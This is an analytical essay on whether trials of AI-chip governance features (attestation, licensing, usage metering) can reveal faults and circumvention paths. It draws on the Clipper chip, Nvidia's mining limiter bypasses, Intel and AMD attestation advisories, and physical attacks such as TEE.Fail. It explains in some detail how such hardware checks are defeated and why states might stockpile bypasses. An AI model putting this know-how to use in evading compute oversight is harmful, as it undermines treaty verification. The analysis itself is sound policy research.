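Chip governance features may not need to meet aircraft standards. Three failures a day among a million chips would be a nuisance if each one meant restarting a chip, but a serious problem if each one led to a company being wrongly accused of smuggling. Chips also accumulate use faster than aircraft do. A fleet of a million chips would log a billion chip-hours in six weeks, but this helps only to the extent that hours on different chips count as separate evidence.

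### Ten thousand copies of one fault

Chips of the same model that run identical firmware share the same faults, so testing more of them at once doesn't help find a fault triggered by a date. VMware's leftover expiry date, for example, affected servers with Update 2 as soon as their clocks reached midnight. A trial on 10,000 of those servers would have revealed no more about it than a trial on one.

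A fault can also depend on how long a chip has been running. AMD (2023) warns in its *Revision Guide for AMD Family 17h Models 30h-3Fh Processors* that a processor core may hang about 1,044 days after the last system reset because it fails to leave a power-saving state. AMD planned no fix and advised customers to reboot before then or disable that state. No 90-day trial could reveal this fault, however many chips took part. Setting the date forward in a laboratory would probably not reveal it either, because the time is counted from the last reset. An operator who started a whole cluster on the same day could see many of its cores hang at about the same time.

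Many faults are only partly shared between chips. For these, statisticians use an effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the actual ones. If ρ is the correlation between any two chips, n chips have an effective sample size of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 chips have an effective sample size of 99, and adding more chips can never raise it above 100. If the example trial had an effective sample size of 99, its rule-of-three limit would rise from 3 failures a day to roughly 340. The maker can't estimate ρ from a trial without failures, because correlation shows up only in how failures cluster.

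Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied how doubts about whether tests are independent should affect an assessor's confidence. They showed that if tests are strongly correlated, a system that fails more often than the permitted 1 time in 10,000 can still be almost certain to pass every test, however many are run.

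They then modeled an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successive tests are positively correlated, and calculated the lowest confidence consistent with that assessor's beliefs. As tests without failures accumulated, this confidence rose and then fell toward zero, because a very long clean record starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that whoever judges the results is missing failures.

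This calculation is deliberately pessimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assuming that tests are independent sometimes makes little or no difference and sometimes has an effect too large to ignore. For identical chips running identical firmware, a large effect seems more likely.

A trial can partly make up for shared faults by covering more sites. An unmonitored service or a badly planned update affects every chip in a data center, so for these faults the sample size is the number of data centers. If the 10,000 chips are in four data centers and none has a site-wide failure, the risk per site could still be as high as 53% under the exact version of the rule of three. If the same chips are spread over 30 data centers, again with no site-wide failures, the limit falls to about 10%.

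Even a varied trial differs from later use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much evidence about an autonomous vehicle carries over to a new setting. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting provided as much evidence as about 120 in the new one, even though the new setting contained fewer adverse scenarios. Chip features would probably move to a more adverse setting, from cooperative operators to owners who resent them. The formulas also don't work for attackers, because attackers do not strike at random.

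### False alarms

A trial is much better at measuring failures that happen often, such as false alarms. Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips once a day, and 0.01% of the checks fail by mistake, perhaps because of a lost message or a wrong clock. Each chip gives a false alarm about once in 27 years, but the regulator gets 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year.

If owners tamper with ten chips a year and the check catches all of them, only one flag in 366 points to real tampering. Inspectors who have closed hundreds of cases without finding anything will take the next one less seriously, and a real offender can claim the flag is another glitch. If the regulator instead disables every flagged chip without inspecting it, it blocks ten legitimate chips a day.

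Requiring a second failed check before acting would remove nearly all random false alarms, but not those with a persistent cause, such as a valid firmware version missing from the verifier's list. If every false alarm were random, both checks would fail by chance only once in 100 million times, and 100,000 chips would produce one false case in about 1,000 days. Shared causes also make alarms arrive together, so an average of ten a day could mean none for months and then thousands in one morning, all at the same company.

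A trial that checked 10,000 chips daily for 90 days would include 900,000 checks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would produce about 90 false alarms. If they were independent, the maker could estimate the rate to within about 20%. It could also see how many false alarms disappeared on a second check. If the feature only logged failures, no customer would lose the use of a chip.

The logs need to record what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can override a vehicle's planned action and can fail either by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that when logs do not separate the two errors, assessors may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to use the data cautiously. They also point out that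 once the monitor has intervened, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Log-only operation avoids this problem because a flagged chip keeps running, and staff can check afterward whether anything was wrong.

Missed violations are harder to measure. If every chip in the trial is legitimate, 900,000 correct passes don't show how often the check would miss a chip with swapped firmware. The organizers would have to plant violations themselves, and the rule of three gives the number they need. If the check catches all of 30 planted chips, it could still be missing up to about 10% of violations. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 planted chips, all of them caught.

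## Whether anyone will attack a trial

A meter that supplies free electricity at 180 volts will do so at the first brown-out, whether or not anyone is looking. A circumvention path stays hidden until someone looks for it and finds it. Even then, the maker learns of it only if the finder reports it or the maker notices someone using it. If nobody looks, 21.6 million chip-hours reveal no more about circumvention paths than one hour does. Whether a trial reveals any of these faults therefore depends on who attacks it and whether they have a reason to disclose what they find.

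### Why a state might wait

The attacker that matters most to a treaty is a state, which can afford a long search and need not publish anything. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modeled when an attacker who already has a way into a target's computers should use it, given that using it may alert the target. Their model fits a circumvention path well. It has three main quantities:

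- The stakes, s, are what the attacker would gain by using the path now. The attacker knows today's stakes and how likely various future stakes are, but not when they will arise.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that the path will still work next year if the attacker uses it this year.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone.

Let V be the value of holding a working path. Gains a year away count for a little less than gains today, so the model multiplies them by a discount factor w, typically 0.9. Using the path now brings s plus wSV, which is the expected value of what remains afterward. Waiting brings wPV. Using it is therefore better when

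s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the threshold for use, which is the future value the attacker expects to lose by acting now. V depends on the threshold the attacker chooses, so Axelrod and Iliev calculate V for each possible threshold and pick the one that makes V largest. They illustrate this with stakes set each year by the roll of a die. The table shows some of their results, along with results from applying their formula to a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

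| Possible stakes in a year | Persistence | Stealth | Lowest stakes worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 (always use) |
| 1 to 6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 (always use) |
| 1 to 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8 |
| The same every year | Any | Any | Always use |

An attacker who has found a way around a feature should hold it back if using it would probably reveal it, if it will still work later, and if rare occasions are worth far more than ordinary ones. A state that can get around a treaty's metering feature could well be in this position, because treaty partners would investigate a suspicious reading and the state would gain most in the year it decided to break the treaty.

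A state gains almost nothing by defeating a feature during a trial, because nobody depends on the feature yet. Using an attack path early can also reduce its later value. Suppose a trial lasts three years, an attack path will be worth 100 units once reliance begins, an unused path has a 0.95 chance of surviving each year, and the state discounts future value by a factor of 0.9 a year. If the state waits, the path is worth 100 × (0.9 × 0.95)³, or about 62 units today. If it uses the path once in the first year, and that cuts the path's chance of surviving the year to 0.2, the remaining value is about 13 units.

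The state might still want to check that its attack path works. It can do this privately on chips it owns, unless the feature involves a remote server. To learn whether a regulator's verifier accepts a false report, for example, the state has to send it one, and the regulator might notice the attempt in a well-kept log. This is probably an ordinary trial's best chance of surprising a state.

Persistence could be high. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on Chrome and Firefox in which a second person independently found only about 3% to 5% of the known flaws over three years. That implies a persistence of 98% or 99% a year, if rediscovery is the only way to lose a path. But the figures date from before 2014, and persistence falls as more people search, so easier automated searching would lower it.

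The evidence for the model is thin. Axelrod and Iliev apply it to four cases and find that three fit, but they had to judge the stakes, stealth and persistence after the event. In the case that does not fit, China cut off exports of rare earths in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries then invested in production elsewhere, and China lost the ability to apply the same pressure again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited. States can evidently misjudge the timing, so an impatient one might occasionally attack a trial.

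Even an attack in progress may go unnoticed. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, went undetected for 17 months, partly because it kept the control panel from showing what was happening. In one data set that Axelrod and Iliev cite, attacks on previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, more than three times as long as a 90-day trial. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, and a trial is designed to have low stakes.

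### Who makes a path known

Some attackers have no reason to wait. Academic researchers gain by publishing an attack, paid testers by reporting it to whoever pays them, and people who profit directly by using it as soon as they have it. In the model, a thief with stolen credit card numbers faces the same stakes every year, so waiting would only risk losing the opportunity.

In a cautious trial, nobody would profit from defeating a feature that only keeps logs. Operators who volunteered would have no grievance to act on either. But CNAS has proposed trying licensing on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. That trial would draw real attacks, because a smuggler holding a disabled chip would want it working at once, although one who succeeded might keep the method secret.

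Two security features that reached the public in the last few decades show what researchers and profit-seekers each reveal.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that sent an encrypted copy of each call's key along with the call. Two government agencies each held half of what the police needed to decrypt that copy, and would release their halves when a court authorized a wiretap. Like a governance feature, the chip sat in equipment whose owner might want to defeat it.

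The scheme worked only if owners could not use the cipher while withholding the key. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) calls this "escrow binding" and says it was the main reason the government put the system in hardware. Several outside experts with security clearances reviewed the cipher with limited time and resources and reported no shortcut for breaking it, but a weakness emerged in the binding.

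Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found it. AT&T made the telephones that used the chip, but the access came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the system. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that NSA staff briefed the laboratory and let Blaze and a colleague post a factual summary online. A week later the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters. Blaze came home with permission to publish and samples of a newer card for encrypting email and data, which used the same escrow system. According to a 1994 article in the archive of the EFF, a digital rights group, Blaze worked as an unpaid volunteer without a contract.

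*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a check meant to enforce escrow was too weak. A modified application could use the cipher, and even communicate with unmodified devices, without the police being able to decrypt its messages. Blaze circulated the paper in April 1994, a year after the government announced the Clipper chip and two months after it adopted the standard.

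On June 2, NIST, the government standards agency that had issued the specification, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the designers had known a user could defeat the feature with "substantial time and trouble" and had accepted this. NIST added that the method was too slow for telephone calls and that using another device would be a simpler way to avoid wiretaps. According to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, the NSA considered a stronger check for the production cards but made a smaller change that lengthened the attack by only 10%. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist on the government's review team who supported Clipper, did not think the flaw undermined it, and said in a news story copied to the Cypherpunks mailing list that "it's good to know what the vulnerabilities are."

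The case supports early access, with some qualifications. The cleared reviewers examined the cipher, while Blaze studied how the devices enforced escrow, partly because studying the cipher required classified information. The type of sample mattered too. Blaze already had two of the telephones, but testing their chips would have meant removing them and building equipment to communicate with them, while the card came with a documented interface. Testers given a sealed server could likewise waste much of their time getting access to the chip.

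People may not have needed a sample to suspect the flaw. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff, who seems to have noticed the same possible weakness independently and posted about it in an online discussion group in January 1994. If NIST's account is right, the designers already knew about the flaw, and the tests mostly helped everyone else learn of it. Such tests would still be useful for a treaty, because its members would want to know which weaknesses the maker had decided to accept.

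The National Research Council argued that bypassing escrow only has to be harder than building a separate encryption system without it. Chip governance has to meet a higher standard, because a state that cannot easily make or buy equivalent AI chips will put far more effort into bypassing the controls on the ones it has. Clipper faced little pressure of that kind. Its use was voluntary, and Blaze thinks it would have failed anyway because of its cost and the danger of keeping so many keys in one database.

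### Nvidia's hash-rate limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up gaming cards, and Nvidia wanted more of the cards to reach gamers. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* reports that, before the launch, Nvidia described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, and said that going back to an older driver would not restore full mining speed.

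The limiter failed the next month. Nvidia published a developer driver that lacked the complete limiter, and two technology news sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that cards using the driver mined at full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the driver inadvertently included code for internal development. Nvidia withdrew the driver. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the company then changed the cards shipping from mid-May to require a newer driver.

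| Version | Cards | Introduced | What happened | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RTX 3060 | February 2021 | Nvidia's own driver restored full speed in March 2021 | About a month |
| 2 | RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti; new variants of the 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti and 3060 | From May 2021 | Mining software reached 70% of full speed by August 2021 and 100% in May 2022 | About three months in part, a year in full |
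| 3 | RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB | 2022 | Mining software reached 90% later in 2022 | Less than a year |

The later breaks came from companies and programmers who made mining software. NiceHash, one of these companies, announced the full bypass of version 2 on May 7, 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reported an independent check of the result. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) covered the bypass of version 3. TechPowerUp wrote that Nvidia had reportedly removed the limiter entirely in driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes.

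These attackers behaved as the model predicts for steady stakes. Every day at half speed cost a miner money, so miners used partial bypasses as soon as they existed instead of saving them for later. The companies behind the bypasses also advertised them, because they wanted miners to use their software. But Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* noted that NiceHash did not reveal its method, presumably to hinder a fix. Nvidia therefore learned that a bypass existed, but would have had to study NiceHash's software to find out how it worked.

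The March failure resembles VMware's leftover expiry date because in both cases staff released code meant for internal use. A trial could have revealed it even if nobody attacked the limiter, but only if someone was measuring mining speed. In log-only operation, the limiter would not have slowed any cards, so miners would have had no need to bypass it, and Nvidia could have ended the trial believing that the limiter was sound.

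### What silence is worth

Suppose a trial ends and nobody has reported a circumvention path. How much more confident should the regulator be? That depends on the chance, d, that the trial would have brought a path to light if there was one. If the regulator's earlier estimate that a path exists was p, the estimate after a silent trial is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For a trial with no invited attackers, a d of 5% seems reasonable. It could be the product of a 50% chance that a capable outsider looks for a path, a 50% chance that the search succeeds, and a 20% chance that the maker hears about it. If p starts at 50%, silence lowers it only to 49%. If the organizers invite attackers, somebody certainly looks. With a 75% chance of success and an 80% chance that the maker hears, d rises to 60%, and silence lowers p to 29%.

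| Estimate before the trial | After silence, d = 5% | After silence, d = 60% | After silence, d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 49% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 79% | 62% | 29% |

These inputs are guesses, but the pattern holds for any plausible values. When few people are looking, a lack of reports barely changes the estimate, whatever it was before. A regulator who starts out pessimistic needs a very thorough search to become comfortable. Lowering the estimate from 50% to 10% requires a d of about 89%.

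Adding chips or time to a trial helps only if it leads to more searching, and the searches have to differ from one another. If three red teams each had an independent 60% chance of exposing a path and found nothing, the estimate would fall from 50% to 6%. But if 60% of possible paths are of a kind that any good team finds, and the other 40% need equipment or knowledge that none of the teams has, the first team lowers the estimate to 29% and the next two don't change it. Testers with the same training and tools pose the same problem as identical chips with the same firmware.

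### Bounties and red teams as stand-ins for a state

A regulator cares less about whether a path exists than about whether a hostile state will have one when the regulator starts relying on the feature. In the same example, suppose the state would find every easy path and half of the hard ones. Before any testing, the chance that it will have a path is 40%, with 30% from easy paths and 10% from hard ones. If a red team then searches and finds nothing, that rules out the easy paths and the chance falls to 14%. Testing by a team less capable than the state is therefore still very useful, because it removes the paths the state would have found most easily.

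This assumes that the state and the red team would find the same easy paths, which is the main point in dispute. The low rediscovery rate in browsers suggests that two groups searching the same product mostly find different flaws. Axelrod and Iliev report more than 800 serious problems in Chrome and more than 400 in Firefox over three years, and they expect new versions to keep adding more. If a product has 800 flaws and testers find 40 of them at random, they have a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw that a state is holding in reserve. If the product has only five flaws and they find three, the chance is 60%.

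Clipper's escrow check was a small target, and Shirriff, Blaze and the chip's designers all noticed that it was weak, according to NIST and Blaze. A limited feature such as a permit check or a usage counter is more like Clipper than like a browser, and its makers can help keep it that way by limiting how much of it has to be trusted. If the feature depends on a large driver or a general-purpose operating system, the browser figures become more relevant, and a bounty will remove only a small share of the vulnerabilities a state might hold.

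Another problem is that ordinary bounties can't match what a valuable attack could sell for. Axelrod and Iliev reported that companies such as Microsoft paid bounties for new ways to attack their products, but that most of the market was less open. The most valuable attacks sold for over $100,000, and the US government was the biggest buyer. Those prices are more than a decade old, and a way around chip licensing could be worth much more. If it let a buyer use 10,000 disabled chips, each worth $10,000 more to the buyer when working, it would be worth up to $100 million. Bounties mostly attract people who would not sell to a smuggler or a foreign government at any price, or who fear the consequences of doing so.

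The bounty can still hurt a state that already has an attack path. More searching lowers the path's persistence, which lowers both its value and the threshold for using it. The state gains nothing by using the path during the trial, so it probably still won't, but the path may have stopped working by the time the state needs it. The count of reports understates this benefit of the bounty, because a tester who removes a state's path never learns that the state had it.

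Most testers can't try some of the methods an attacker might use. Axelrod and Iliev point out that an attacker's resource may include an insider or the deception of staff, alone or together with technical flaws. A state could also destroy many more chips while looking for a flaw than a bounty hunter could afford to buy. A red team can imitate part of this if the organizers give it design documents, plenty of chips and permission to trick the staff who issue licenses. That costs more and gives more people knowledge that would be dangerous if it leaked, so the organizers have to trust the team.

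The organizers can at least measure how good their testers are by planting known weaknesses in some of the trial units, without telling the testers where, and counting how many the testers find. If the testers find 12 of 20, the best estimate of their success rate is 60%, with a 95% range of about 36% to 81%. If they report everything they find, and find no unplanted weakness, a regulator who initially put the chance of an attack path at 50% should lower it to between 16% and 39%. Even that is probably optimistic, because the organizers can plant only weaknesses they have thought of, and regulators worry most about paths that nobody on the maker's side has imagined.

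## Repairing what a trial reveals

Finding a fault helps only if the maker can repair it before anyone relies on the feature. Whether the maker can do so, which is the argument's third premise, depends mostly on where the fault is. A feature such as attestation rests on six layers, from the software on a verifier's servers, which staff can change in an afternoon, to the chip's circuits, which nobody can change after manufacture.

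| Layer | What a repair takes | What the maker cannot repair in chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Server software, which checks reports and issues licenses | Whoever runs the server installs an update | Nothing, if everyone who runs a copy updates it |
| Driver, through which the server's operating system uses the chip | The owner installs a new version | Old versions that owners keep |
| Signed firmware | The maker signs a new version, and the owner installs it, often through the server's manufacturer | Chips whose owners refuse the update, and models the maker no longer supports |
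| Keys and certificates | The maker revokes a certificate and issues another | A key fused into the chip |
| Fixed boot code, which runs first and checks the firmware's signature | New chips | Any fault in the code |
| Silicon | New chips, or firmware that works around the fault | Any fault that firmware cannot work around |

### Server software and drivers

Microsoft reversed its faulty server code in under thirty minutes, and Google replaced its expired certificate in about four hours. Repairs take longer when customers run the checking software themselves. Intel supplies a library that checks the signed reports from its processors. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that the library sometimes omitted security advisories that applied to a machine, though it still correctly determined whether the machine was up to date. Intel first identified the problem with its updates of autumn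 2024 and released a corrected library about a year later. Intel (2026) published a medium-severity advisory on August 11 for what looks like the same fault. A regulator running its own verifier would also have to track and install such fixes.

A fault in a shared protocol is harder to repair, because every company that uses the protocol has to change. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a flaw that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found in a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A client could check a legitimate server and still end up connected to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none solved the problem. The flaw affected products from Meta and Edgeless Systems, and a working group at the IETF, which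 writes internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on the protocol. According to SC Media, the protocol is vulnerable because it checks a server's software and not its location. A regulator should therefore not treat a passed attestation check as evidence of where a chip is.

Drivers run on the owner's machine, so an owner who prefers a faulty version can keep it. Nvidia could remove the driver that disabled its mining limiter from its website, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. Its later requirement for a newer driver did not apply to cards already sold. A governance feature that depends on a driver has the same weakness unless the chip itself rejects old versions.

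### Signed firmware

Firmware gives the chip's designer more control, because the chip refuses any version the designer has not signed. With rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne describe, the chip also refuses any version numbered lower than a value in its secure memory, so an owner cannot go back to a faulty version. But since normally only the designer can sign an update, a regulator that discovers a fault in a trial cannot repair it without the designer's help.

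The update also passes through several companies before it reaches the chip. AMD's SEV-SNP protects a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company that owns the server. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* reports a missing check in AMD's firmware that a server administrator could exploit without physical access. AMD fixed this with new firmware, but it tells customers to get it from their server's manufacturer as part of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine.

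The dates in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) show how long repairs can take. AMD released fixes for its main server processors between November 10 and December 15, 2025, and for embedded versions between January 30 and April 13, 2026. It published the advisory on August 11, 2026, nine months after the first fix. Waiting gave customers time to update before attackers learned of the problem, but it also meant customers had no public reason to hurry. TechSpot described a similar delay with a flaw in AMD's version of the TPM, a component that stores keys and helps a computer prove its state. Updates had been available for months when AMD published its bulletin in August 2026, but owners still had to install them.

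Licensing could shorten this last step, since owners who must renew their licenses also have to keep up with patches. A treaty would need a similar rule for attestation, or owners with something to hide would have a good reason to keep the faulty version.

A firmware update can also remove a protection. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that an AMD update had disabled memory encryption on consumer Ryzen processors, without a release note. Users could still switch the setting on and off in the menu, but it had no effect, and Windows users had no way to tell. AMD had never advertised the feature on those chips, although its engineers had confirmed that it worked. *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026) reported on June 19 that the company would restore it in a July update after users complained. Attestation would not have caught the problem, because AMD had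 signed the firmware and a verifier would have seen an approved version. Someone has to test whether the feature still works after each update, which is a reason to keep some trial machines running after reliance begins.

Makers also stop issuing updates for older chips. In August 2026, a researcher reported a possible weakness in some older AMD processors. AMD replied in *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) that security support for those processors had ended and that an attacker would already need administrator rights. Intel warns that it may not even assess processors past the end of their servicing period. A treaty could easily last longer than a maker's support for the chips it covers, so its members might need a contract that requires the maker to keep issuing repairs.

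### Keys, boot code and silicon

If an attacker copies a chip's private key, the maker can revoke the chip's certificate so that verifiers stop trusting it. But the maker may not be able to give the chip a new key. The H100's key is fused in, so revoking it would leave the chip unable to prove its identity. If the owner was innocent, this would put a legitimate chip out of service. Revocation also works only if someone notices the theft.

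The first code a chip runs is its fixed boot code. Makers put it in permanent memory so that attackers cannot alter it, but this also means the makers cannot correct it. Petrie and Aarne point out that physical interference at start-up can defeat the signature check on chips that lack defenses against it. Designers know of defenses, such as repeating the important steps and comparing the results, but they have to build them in before the chip ships. The maker of the South African meters was able to replace the permanent memory in 100,000 of them. Boot code is built into the chip itself, so the same repair would require replacing the chip.

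Some faults in silicon have a workaround. Operators can avoid AMD's 1,044-day hang, for example, by rebooting in time. Intel and AMD can also change how a processor carries out some instructions by updating its microcode, a kind of firmware inside the processor. If neither approach works, the repair has to wait until new hardware displaces the old at the frontier, which takes 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Repairs could be faster if governance features sat in parts that operators can replace. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting them in a server's network card or in the plug-in module that manages the server. Data center operators can already swap such a module without changing the motherboard, for example when a security problem calls for new hardware. If the feature were in that module, its maker could repair even a hardware fault by mailing out new modules. But an owner can more easily separate a plug-in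 part from the accelerator, or feed it false readings. A replaceable part might still suit a trial, since nobody depends on the feature yet and its designers expect to make changes.

### Intel's record with attestation

Of the four features, attestation has the longest public record of repairs. Intel offers it through SGX, which protects a single application's data, and the newer TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Intel groups the fixes for both into numbered rounds, and round 21 came in February 2026. The *Platform Security Guidance* covers the last five rounds, which began in February 2024, and lists 24 security advisories. Intel has a label for weaknesses it does not plan to fix, but none of the 24 has it.

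| Server processors | Advisories that applied | Fixed by a new TDX module | Fixed by microcode that can load while the server runs | Fixed by a BIOS update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4th-generation Xeon Scalable | 16 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Xeon 6 (Granite Rapids) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The TDX module, the signed firmware that manages the protected virtual machines, accounts for half of the repairs on the 4th-generation chips. All six advisories for the Xeon 6 date from August 2025 or later, so its lower total may only reflect less time in use. On August 11, 2026, Intel (2026) released fixes for further weaknesses in TDX modules, which it rated high severity.

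This is good evidence for the third premise. Intel repeatedly learned of faults in a security feature that customers were using, and it repaired them without replacing chips. Outsiders found some of the faults. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a blog on security practice, lists published attacks on the protected-computing features of Intel or AMD in each year from 2023 to 2025. But Intel had thousands of customers and years of attention from researchers, and a trial on a few thousand chips would have much less of both.

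Besides patching machines, a repair requires verifiers to stop accepting unpatched ones. In each round of fixes, Intel issues new certificates for the processors' keys and new reference data, so that a verifier can tell an updated machine from an outdated one. Verifiers can request the new reference data on the day Intel discloses the weaknesses, but by default they get it 12 months later. Intel disclosed the latest round on February 10, 2026, so a verifier with the default setting can still accept a machine without those fixes as up to date until February 10, 2027.

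The delay suits cloud companies, which need time to update thousands of servers, but a regulator that allowed it would give a dishonest owner a year to exploit a published weakness. If the regulator required the new data at once, it would flag every honest operator that had not finished updating. Phala's customers already face that problem. A trial could measure how long operators need, and the regulator could then set a shorter grace period. Without a shorter period, a firmware fault found less than a year before reliance begins may still be unpatched on some machines at that point.

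Intel leaves some weaknesses for customers to handle. In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research center CISPA, and Google reported that a malicious cloud company could infer sensitive data from virtual machines protected by TDX. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that customers can prevent this by following its guidance on writing software. That may be reasonable when the customer wants the protection, but in chip governance the software often belongs to the party under inspection, which has no reason to write it carefully.

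### When the attacker owns the building

Intel's 24 advisories do not cover physical attacks, the class that matters most for exported chips. In October 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could undermine attestation on current Intel and AMD processors, and on Nvidia GPUs that depend on them. According to Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia had by then been shipping H100s with protected computing for about two years.

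The TEE.Fail researchers had told Intel about the attack in April, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. On October 28, Intel stated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. The same day, AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because it also considered such attacks out of scope. Nvidia acknowledged the report and, according to Cybersecurity Help, was preparing a statement. Petrie and Aarne had observed in April that Nvidia did not claim to protect against sophisticated physical tampering.

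Both processor makers had taken the same position in February 2025, when other researchers reported a related weakness, according to SecurityWeek. Intel also mentioned an additional encryption feature on some of its Xeon processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically. That advice is sensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, which has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, but it is useless for an exported chip, because the person responsible for guarding the server may be the attacker.

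When a maker calls an attack "out of scope", it has not promised to stop that attack, though it may still be able to. The AMD firmware weakness with the long list of repair dates also required physical access, and AMD noted that it fell outside the protection the company offers. AMD repaired it anyway, as an extra precaution, because new firmware was enough to fix it.

The 2025 weaknesses are harder to repair. The Hacker News (2025) quotes researchers who found a related weakness as saying that a defense would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. Intel and AMD had left out one kind of check so that they could protect much larger memories, and an update cannot easily restore it. In September 2026, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported another physical attack, found by researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich,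 Durham University and Google, that works on up-to-date Intel and AMD systems.

On November 12, 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, notes that the protection is part of the silicon, so it does nothing for older chips. The Versal chips are also not data center GPUs, which draw far more power and are harder to seal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both anti-tamper hardware and the enforcement of limits on compute use as unsolved problems.

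The third premise therefore holds for most software and firmware faults and for some silicon faults. It fails for physical attacks like those found in 2025, unless the trial starts early enough for designers to apply its lessons to the next chip.

### Discoveries that nobody can repair

Finding a weakness that can't be repaired can still be useful, because it can lead officials to stop relying on the feature. Suppose a government is deciding whether to approve an export on the condition that the chips carry attestation. It values the sale at 10 if the feature holds and at −30 if the buyer can defeat it, and it estimates a 20% chance of defeat. The expected value of approving is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Suppose also that a trial would expose an existing weakness 60% of the time, and that the government would then refuse the export. With the trial, the chance of approving a sale to a buyer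 who can defeat the feature falls from 20% to 8%, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 − 0.08 × 30 = 5.6.

The warning has value only if it can change the decision. If the government had put the chance of defeat at 80%, it would have refused with or without a trial. The 2025 findings are therefore less valuable as a warning, because the makers had already said publicly that they did not protect against physical attacks, and a careful official would have expected the result. Still, an exclusion in a technical document is easy to overlook, and the researchers also showed whether an attack would take a national laboratory or a small university team, which the exclusion did not.

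If a trial reveals a weakness in a feature, officials can keep the feature and add other safeguards. Petrie and Aarne think that software checks backed by today's protected processors may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. Between states, they see such checks as a stopgap until better hardware exists, and they would add seals that show tampering, independent sensors and intelligence agencies that look for cheating. A government that knows owners can defeat a chip's protections could also allow its export only to data centers that admit inspectors. Each of these measures takes time to negotiate, so it is more useful to find the weakness before the treaty text is final.

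The 2025 findings also suggest a weakness that chipmakers still choosing a design should avoid. The researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, explained that the attack reached Nvidia's attestation because Nvidia's system uses protected virtual machines on Intel or AMD processors as its starting point for trust. A feature that checked everything on the accelerator would not have that weakness, though it could have others.

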